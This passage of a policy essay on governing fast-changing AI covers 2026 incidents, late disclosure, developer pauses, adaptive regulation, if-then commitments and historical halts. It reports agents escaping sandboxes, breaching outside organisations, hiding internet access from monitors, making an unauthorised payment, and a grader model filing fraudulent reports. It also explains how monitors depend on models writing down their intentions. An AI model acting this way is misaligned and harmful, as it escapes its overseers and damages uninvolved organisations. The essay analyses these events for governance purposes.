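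| GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27 April | Flattery and agreement with dangerous ideas | Withdrawal from 28 April |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Before July 2026 | During internal use | 20 July | Public submission against instructions | Pause, new tests and monitoring |
| Anthropic's security tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Breaches of three organisations | Pause in some tests and training |
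| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 10 September | Government told on 10 September | Access to non-public files | Notice to the government |
| Unauthorised payment by an OpenAI model | 26 June 2026 | September | October | Use of someone else's cryptocurrency | Limits on internet access, more monitoring |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | 19 July, with signs from late May | 21 July | Intrusion, two weeks of repairs | Model locked away, some training paused |
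| OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | After about 15 minutes | 25 September | Limited internet access | Second pause |

### Why disclosure took so long

Some delays occurred because nobody was looking for the failures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's page for disclosing them. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not find or disclose them until months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. The model's reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical. The AI model that graded its work did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong.

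Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, who argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it "pays out anyway", which makes the cheating more likely. A missed failure can make the next one worse. An overlooked crack in a reactor may grow, but it doesn't make other cracks harder to detect.

In other cases OpenAI knew about an incident but did not think it needed a public announcement. In one, its agents had edited a public wiki, and the incident became widely known only after outsiders reported it. SiliconANGLE explains that OpenAI had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not want, as a matter for research papers. It handled the attack on Hugging Face as a security breach and announced it the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company conceded its disclosure practices "need to expand".

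The wiki case shows a weakness in incident reporting that nuclear regulators have mostly avoided. A stuck valve clearly concerns the people responsible for safety, but an agent's edit to a website without permission could be a research finding, a security breach or a nuisance, and how it is classified determines who hears about it. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a procedure for publishing such cases, along with the company's first six reports.

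The reported scale then grew quickly. On 28 July OpenAI described a "small number" of cases in which its models used accounts on other services. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. California sued in November. According to Infobae, the state said OpenAI had made 27 cases public but privately admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. California also accused the company of answering a demand for documents with a 14-page letter about information it had already disclosed.

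These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the figures measure different things. One incident can affect several organisations, and OpenAI says it chooses which reports to publish by their severity. Some of the growth came from the company searching its old records, which people would want it to do. OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR, whose report KPBS carried, that California appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer had found. Even so, the people best placed to limit the damage were often the last to know. An organisation that isn't told about an intrusion for 84 days can't respond during that time by changing stolen passwords or checking its files.

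### How organisations usually respond

OpenAI's reports are unusually detailed for accounts of AI failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news stories. The database's founders were inspired by aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong so that everyone can avoid it.

The database's editors had labelled material on 48 of the incidents as responses. Richards and colleagues read these responses and found that 97% did not fit the database's own definition, an official statement from an organisation responsible for the AI. Those that did not fit came from victims, legislators or other people affected, or were comments that companies gave to journalists, often to blame someone else. Only five of the labelled responses were official statements that a developer or user of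 the AI had volunteered. In these five, the organisations promised improvement but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

One of the five came from Microsoft after it released a chatbot called Tay in 2016. Tay began posting racist messages on Twitter within a day, and Microsoft published an article about learning from the experience. Seven years later the company released Sydney and again discovered in public how its chatbot behaved with determined users. The fault was different, because the technology had changed completely.

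Richards and colleagues also found that companies did not respond more often when everyone knew they were responsible. They saw tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users did. The cases of 2026 fit this pattern. Hugging Face was a well-known company that had already announced the break-in and begun its own investigation. OpenAI helped it almost immediately and later contributed to Hugging Face's review of the incident.

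The database is a biased sample, because journalists prefer surprising stories and volunteers choose which ones to submit. Richards and colleagues therefore don't claim that their percentages apply to all AI failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a later total of 1,460 incidents, but part of the increase may come from more reporting rather than more harm. The paper describes even these imperfect counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

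Incident counts can also penalise companies for reporting their own failures. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents behaving badly, took 24 of its cases from public documents, and 21 of these came from reports that Anthropic had published about its own models. This reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. If customers and regulators judge companies by such totals, the company that checks its models least carefully may appear safest. INPO dealt with a similar problem among reactor owners by sharing lessons without naming the plant.

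### Pauses and withheld releases

After the attack on Hugging Face, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. For two weeks, it paused the training that prepares new models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Within a week of restarting that run, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

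On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Playtech reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes and a researcher began checking three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Noticing a problem in minutes instead of weeks is a large improvement, but two and a half hours is a long time for an agent that can try hundreds of actions an hour.

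Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. That same week, OpenAI disclosed that agents had accessed data on American government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

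OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days for the pause, which matches a count from the day of the incident. California says the pause lasted five days, apparently counting from about the time of the announcement. OpenAI used the pause to block models' access to the live internet and to have teams of agents try to break out of the improved environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. It said that agents no longer had an easy way to get online and hide this from the monitors.

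OpenAI had also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set. This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer will act on what a review finds. The reviews during the staged release of GPT-2 found no reason to stop, but this one did, and OpenAI shelved the model despite great pressure to release new products. Inc. Russia later reported uncertainty about the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had not confirmed any link with the incidents.

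Anthropic also paused some work. At the end of August it said it had stopped outside security evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, at least six weeks later, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

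Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. If so, Anthropic halted because of a danger it expected, which is what critics of gradual deployment say developers must be willing to do. But smaller research projects continue, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before.

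### Corrections and repeated failures

Defenders of gradual deployment can argue that these failures did limited damage and led to corrections. Nobody is known to have died in the incidents of 2026, and no power station or hospital stopped working. Developers found faults that their tests had missed, built better monitoring, cut off internet access and abandoned a planned release. They did so within months, faster than the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline, although the hotline required two rival governments to agree.

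Some failures happened after OpenAI made its main repairs, but fewer than the disclosure dates suggest. Most of the cases it disclosed in September and October happened in May or June, before those repairs, so they are not evidence that the repairs failed. The incident of 20 September is such evidence. So is one on 6 October, five days after training resumed, when an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Both were much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

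The apparent decline in incidents after July may also be partly due to late discovery. If developers need two or three months to discover some incidents, those from October and November might not be known until early 2027. Faster monitoring makes such delays less likely for the behaviour it covers. But in October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

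The agents also often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking rules, and investigators could read this. Developers may not always have that advantage, and monitoring that relies on it would work much less well on a model that didn't write down its intentions. The lessons about isolating computers and limiting internet access should carry over to stronger models, since they don't depend on what a model writes, but it is much less certain that the lessons about spotting bad intentions will.

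The 2026 failures count most against the usual form of iterative deployment, in which the main decision is when to let customers use a model. The research model that attacked Hugging Face was not meant for customers, and Anthropic's breaches happened in tests meant to make later use safer. A developer could have released every product slowly and still had these failures. Gradual deployment can address them only if it also covers training and testing, with developers withholding access to other agents, powerful tools or the internet until there is evidence that the model will use it safely.

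It also matters who bears the harm when others learn from a failure, as Short pointed out in criticising Wildavsky. OpenAI learned a great deal from the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face spent two weeks cleaning up. California similarly argues in its lawsuit that other companies and the public should not bear the cost of containing dangerous experiments.

OpenAI did not need outside approval to resume training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood said that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI has since let several research groups examine its internal systems, but Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models agreed in advance, and that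 OpenAI can withhold material. By contrast, when the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, the plant's owner could not decide alone to restart it.

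## Can rules and institutions be built to change as fast as AI does?

The NRC could keep Peach Bottom closed because it already had detailed rules for reactors, and reactors change slowly. Anyone who writes similar rules for AI has to guess what the technology will look like when the rules take effect. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* discusses this difficulty, usually called the pacing problem, which is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through, because the original draft had none.

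Adaptive regulation is meant to help rules keep up with technology by planning their revision in advance. When a legislature writes a rule, it also decides when the rule will be reviewed, who will review it and where the evidence will come from. Scholars like the idea, but governments have seldom put it into practice.

### How rarely governments plan to revise their rules

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for American programmes that worked this way. They collected 32 candidates, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, from an earlier survey and from lawyers and officials. Only five met their criteria, which required an agency to commit in advance to re-evaluating a rule from scratch and to gather new evidence for the purpose. Those five dealt with air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed.

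Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies changed their rules without finding out what the old ones had achieved. The highway safety agency did study the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.

Air pollution is the most developed of the five cases. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. The agency's scientists summarise the research and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials decide whether to change a limit. The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Still, the reviews changed policy, making some limits stricter and others looser. Early rules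 on airborne particles dealt with visible smoke. When research showed that smaller particles did more harm, the EPA switched to regulating particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who set the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, became independent of the transport department in 1975. Cargo doors on some DC-10s had failed in flight, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the board's advice about the doors.

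McCray and colleagues also found that planned revision usually came from outside the agency, most often from Congress. Agencies have understandable reasons to dislike it. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, officials who change their minds look weak, and reviewing old rules uses money needed for new ones. Companies may prefer a poor rule they can plan around to one that keeps changing. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) adds that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach, so institutions tend to favour stability over revision.

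A planned review also gives people a reason to do research. If a rule is permanent, hardly anyone will pay to find out whether it was right. Because the EPA was going to review its limits on particle pollution, Congress funded a ten-year research programme to inform those reviews. This incentive could matter a lot for AI, where there is so little evidence.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper published by George Washington University, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because regulators know little about these technologies at first and the technologies keep changing. But it adds special measures for extreme risks. Regulators should specify the outcome they are worried about, then use scenarios to plan for it. According to the paper, some companies will also evade a rule or campaign against it, so regulators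 should prepare for harms that they fail to prevent.

The addition for extreme risks is necessary. The EPA can revise its limits every few years because people can measure the damage from smoke and society survives it. Nobody can collect such evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened. Scenarios help people decide what to look for, but they don't prevent anything unless someone has a duty to act on them.

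### Review dates, adjustable limits and staged licences

A review date leaves a rule in force while someone reconsiders it, as with the American air-quality limits. A sunset clause ends the rule unless someone renews it, which is how New START's limits lapsed. For a rule that guards against catastrophe, a review date is usually the safer choice, because the protection stays in place if people disagree about what to do next.

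Legislators can also fix the aim of a rule and let someone else adjust the numbers. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed that by the end of the century they would halve production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. For chemicals the treaty already covers, its members can tighten the timetable without ratifying a new agreement, and the change binds all of them. In 1990 they decided to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. It helped that scientists could measure the damage and that industry was developing substitutes, neither of which is true of the worst risks from AI.

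In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out new products under supervision, often with a limited number of customers and some relief from the ordinary rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the EU AI Act originally gave every member country until August 2026 to set one up for AI. Sandboxes let regulators learn about a product before writing general rules for it, but they are suitable only if failures inside them stay small. Engineers also call an isolated computer environment a sandbox, and OpenAI's agents got out of one in July 2026.

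Licences granted in stages give a regulator more control. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) contrasts two ways to license a medicine. Under traditional licensing, a drug goes straight from closely watched trials to general use, and no one records the results of most later patients for study. Under adaptive licensing, the regulator approves the drug earlier, but conditionally and only for patients for whom the benefits seem to outweigh the risks. The regulator then uses registries and health records to see how those patients do, and adjusts the licence.

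OpenAI now has a private version of this. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. These stages cover training and testing, where the worst failures of 2026 occurred, but OpenAI itself decides whether its models pass.

### Learning from reported incidents

All these tools need evidence, much of which comes from incident reports. The National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to every civil aviation accident, keeps a database to find patterns that no single crash would reveal, and studies near misses. According to a count cited by McCray and colleagues, the board had made well over 10,000 safety recommendations, and the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80% of them.

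A California law, SB 53, has required something similar of AI developers since January 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law's definition is narrow, though. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly opens files on a government portal, as one did in Australia, might therefore never appear in the state's records. The reporting deadline also runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI discovered some of its incidents months late. A legislature that wants to learn from near misses should define them as reportable and require developers to look for them. INPO did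 both with reactor owners, although it kept the results private.

### Triggers and the case for imperfect commitments

A trigger is an event or capability level at which a stated duty begins. It lets people agree on a rule before they agree on how soon they will need it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, goes through an example in detail:

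- **If** a model can guide a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction,
- **then** its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably keep determined users from getting such help, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them.

A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even store it. People who expect such a model soon will see this commitment as an urgent demand for safeguards, but those who expect it much later, or never, can also accept the commitment because they think it will require little more than some testing.

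It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the trigger. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices a model and some equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with novices who had no model. Researchers can give people similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 just asked the model questions about chemistry or biology. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the trigger, but a good result is weak evidence that it is close, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. The primer therefore suggests a buffer, so that the duty begins when a model gets near the dangerous level.

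Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should adopt such commitments while they are still vague and poorly justified, then revise them as they learn. He compares these early commitments to the rough first version of a software product. Other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, and he thinks the realistic alternative to imperfect commitments is no commitments. He suggests that critics should spend less time complaining about a lack of rigour and more time checking how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the questions they left open.

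Karnofsky concedes that governments cannot easily copy this method, because every change to a law reopens the political fight. He proposes laws that require broad features, such as outside audits, but leave the details to companies. He also proposes expert agencies that start with limited powers, and laws that guide courts in deciding lawsuits over harm. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. This is a possible source of bias, because his argument favours voluntary frameworks like theirs.

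OpenAI has since acted on a trigger in its own framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced in August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level, and the company began releasing it two days later.

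This worked much as Karnofsky had hoped. OpenAI acted before it was certain, as the buffer requires, and the safeguards took substantial resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power. The episode is weaker evidence on whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI was judging its own product.

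### Testing the tools on AI laws

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

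Both powers are useful because developers keep finding more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 10^25 operations when the Act took effect would need only a quarter as many two years later, well below the limit. A fixed limit would gradually stop covering the models it was meant to cover.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed those duties to December 2027 and the ones for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It also banned some AI-generated sexual imagery.

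The EU therefore revised its law in about eight months, after taking more than three years to make it. That is quick for a legislature, and it would be unreasonable to punish companies for not meeting unfinished standards. But people who apply for jobs and loans have to wait 16 months longer for the law's protection.

California's SB 53 has a weaker arrangement. A state department must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The recommendations may improve the debate, although McCray and colleagues found many reviews that led to no changes.

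Illinois passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers, one of the options Karnofsky had suggested. The audits could separate the people who assess the evidence from those who want to release the model, as in the successful American programmes, but they don't begin until 2028. If a new generation of models comes out every four months, at least three more will come out between the end of 2026 and the first audit.

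The quickest arrangement, a White House accord, was also the weakest. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord needed no vote in Congress, but it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and a company can leave without legal penalty.

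### How companies rewrote their own rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments arranged in levels, with stricter safeguards at each. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge.

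Among the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The pacing problem therefore affects the science as well as the law, since people can amend a rule quickly and still have only old evidence to base it on.

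The company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but they mostly didn't. It said a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels, citing a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

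In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company planned to build, by January 2027, an automated method for finding ways past its weapons safeguards at least as well as everyone in its public reward programme combined. In October 2026, the company announced that it had done so. But a goal to build a safeguard doesn't specify what the company should do if a dangerous model is ready before the safeguard is.

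Anthropic's record is mixed by Karnofsky's own test. It has iterated, with eight versions of its policy in 32 months. But it had deliberately left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, and when the time came it restructured the policy instead. The company points out that defining those levels so that compliance was easy would have been worse, but its promise was still least specific about the models for which people most wanted it.

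Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to him as an explicit commitment and had told him to hold the company to it. Both accounts can be true, because a policy's text may allow revision while people rely on what its promoters say about it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some observers now consider such commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make one if Anthropic can't.

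OpenAI has also rewritten its December 2023 framework. According to the Carnegie primer, the first version allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaced these scores with the High and Critical levels and moved persuasion, one of the original risks, out of the framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may now also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that this does not raise the overall level of risk.

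In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* explains that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that the company had largely written in 2023. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company wants these documents to become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous. OpenAI learned from the failure and made its rules stricter, but only after the attack had happened.

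### The pacing problem in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every 4 months, a rule takes 24 months to revise, and each generation carries a 1% risk of a disaster that the old rule misses. Six generations arrive before the revision is finished, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 5.9%. If developers hold back each new generation until someone has reviewed the rule for it, only one generation is exposed to an outdated rule during a revision, and the risk is 1%.

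The risk per generation may also grow as models become more capable. The last column of the table shows the case where it starts at 1% and doubles with each generation.

| Time to revise the rule | Generations exposed | Total risk at 1% each | Total risk if it doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 8 months | 2 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 12 months | 3 | 3.0% | 6.9% |
| 24 months | 6 | 5.9% | 51% |

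To get down to 1%, either developers can wait for the rule or regulators can learn to revise it within four months. If developers wait and reviews stay slow, customers would get only one new generation every two years, rather than six in the same period. Neither method helps if the review fails to find what the old rule missed.

If the risk stayed constant, it would add up to about 2% over the EU's eight months and 14% over a five-year cycle like that of the American air-quality reviews. Anthropic's policy comes closest to changing as fast as the technology. It was revised seven times, on average about every four and a half months, though four of the revisions fell within three months of 2026. Companies can evidently change rules as fast as they build models, so it matters whether they make the rules stricter or looser.

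### Can a flexible rule resist pressure?

A procedure for tightening a rule can usually loosen it too, and the companies that the rule restrains have the most reason to push for loosening it. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) argues for letting AI and its governance evolve together, but lists insufficient oversight among the risks of doing so.

Anthropic's public log of revisions (2026) gives this worry some support. In 2024 the company finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, when it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called that revision minor, and both changes had reasonable explanations, but each relaxed a requirement that had become inconvenient or was about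 to apply. Other revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for instance, gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep it to its public mission, the power to approve the outside reviewers.

To counter the gradual loosening of standards, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers imagine the conditions for a pause that they would have written in about 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people, and act as if they had written them. The essay argues that models have already met those conditions or nearly met them. The exercise is a good way to notice that standards have shifted. However, an author in 2026 can choose the conditions with hindsight, and some shifts are justified because people have learned that a sign they once feared is less dangerous than it sounded.

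Fixed rules can also become badly outdated as technology changes. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the amount. Chemists then learned to detect far smaller traces, and the ban began to cover pesticide residues that posed almost no danger. Congress didn't exempt pesticides from the ban until 1996. A fixed AI rule would become outdated much faster. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models mostly answered questions in a chat window, and a rule written only for those models would barely cover agents that can break into another company's computers.

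The case for revisable rules is strong, but much depends on who can revise them. The Montreal Protocol's quick procedure worked well partly because governments used it to tighten limits they had all accepted. The EPA loosened some of its limits, but only after outside scientists had checked the evidence, and opponents could go to court. At an AI company, the same management usually oversees the tests, decides whether a threshold has been reached and rewrites the threshold. A legislature could let developers tighten their safeguards at any time but require an outside body's consent to relax them. This would slow down some sensible corrections, but it would also make it much harder to abandon a commitment just as it became expensive to keep.

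Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 complicates the criticism of its policy. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October the company began planning measures on the speed of research as well as on dangerous releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it then paused general releases, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not punish the company, at least at first.

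That is evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding rule. But other companies, governments and the public could not have counted on the pause beforehand, and they have no say in when it ends. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary measures. He wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

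## Can adaptation take the place of a halt?

Anthropic's pause covers one company, which can end it whenever it likes. Most people who call for a halt to AI want one that binds every leading developer. Governments and scientists have tried broader halts, with nuclear tests and genetic engineering.

### The nuclear test moratorium

By 1958 fallout had made nuclear tests in the atmosphere deeply unpopular. That summer, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and designed a network of at least 160 monitoring stations to detect secret explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn while they negotiated a treaty. They kept making bombs, and the American arsenal roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961.

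The monitoring stations did not exist yet, so each government relied on its own seismographs and air samples. During the moratorium, researchers found from American test data that underground explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Physicists also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge cavity, so that a 30-kiloton bomb would register like a 100-ton one. A later experiment found a factor of about 70. The United States then paid for a large seismology research programme and a worldwide network of seismographs, which later treaties depended on.

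The halt also hindered safety work. Physicists at Los Alamos feared that some of the new sealed weapons might produce a nuclear explosion in a crash, but they could no longer run the full tests that would settle the question. From 1960 they worked around the halt with about 35 secret experiments, each with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT.

No country was obliged to continue the moratorium. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, so it must have prepared while the moratorium was in force. The United States needed until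 April 1962 to resume atmospheric testing. Countries set off 178 nuclear explosions that year, more than in any other year.

In August 1963 the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had tried to ban underground tests too, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept at most three. The treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could detect the banned tests from abroad. Fallout dropped sharply over the following years, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The three governments carried out more than a thousand further tests underground and went on developing new weapons.

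The treaty was therefore a success for public health but did little to slow the arms race. Governments banned the activities they could check, which were not the most dangerous ones. Anyone designing a halt for AI will be tempted to do the same, for example by limiting public releases because outsiders can see them.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Other genetic research could continue. No inspectors checked compliance, which depended on scientists' reputations and on the agencies that funded their work. There is no clear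 evidence that anyone broke the pause.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced most of the pause with containment requirements that became stricter as the risk increased. Scientists could do the safest experiments on an ordinary laboratory bench. Riskier ones required sealed rooms, filtered air and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for everyone it funded.

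Researchers then tested the fears behind the rules. In one experiment, a team in a high-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Other studies found that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Competition had strained the rules before they were relaxed. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing rivals to clone the insulin gene used a carrier molecule the NIH had not yet approved, and had to destroy the results.

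Asilomar is the best precedent for a halt that ends well, but conditions were unusually easy. The pause lasted seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment. The scientists mostly shared the same funders, few companies had money at stake, and the danger could be tested on mice. Most importantly, the danger turned out to be small, so the case is weak evidence of whether scientists would have kept to strict rules for decades if the danger had been large. The pause also bound only people who wanted to cooperate, and in the same years the Soviet Union was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

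### Proposals to ban or slow AI

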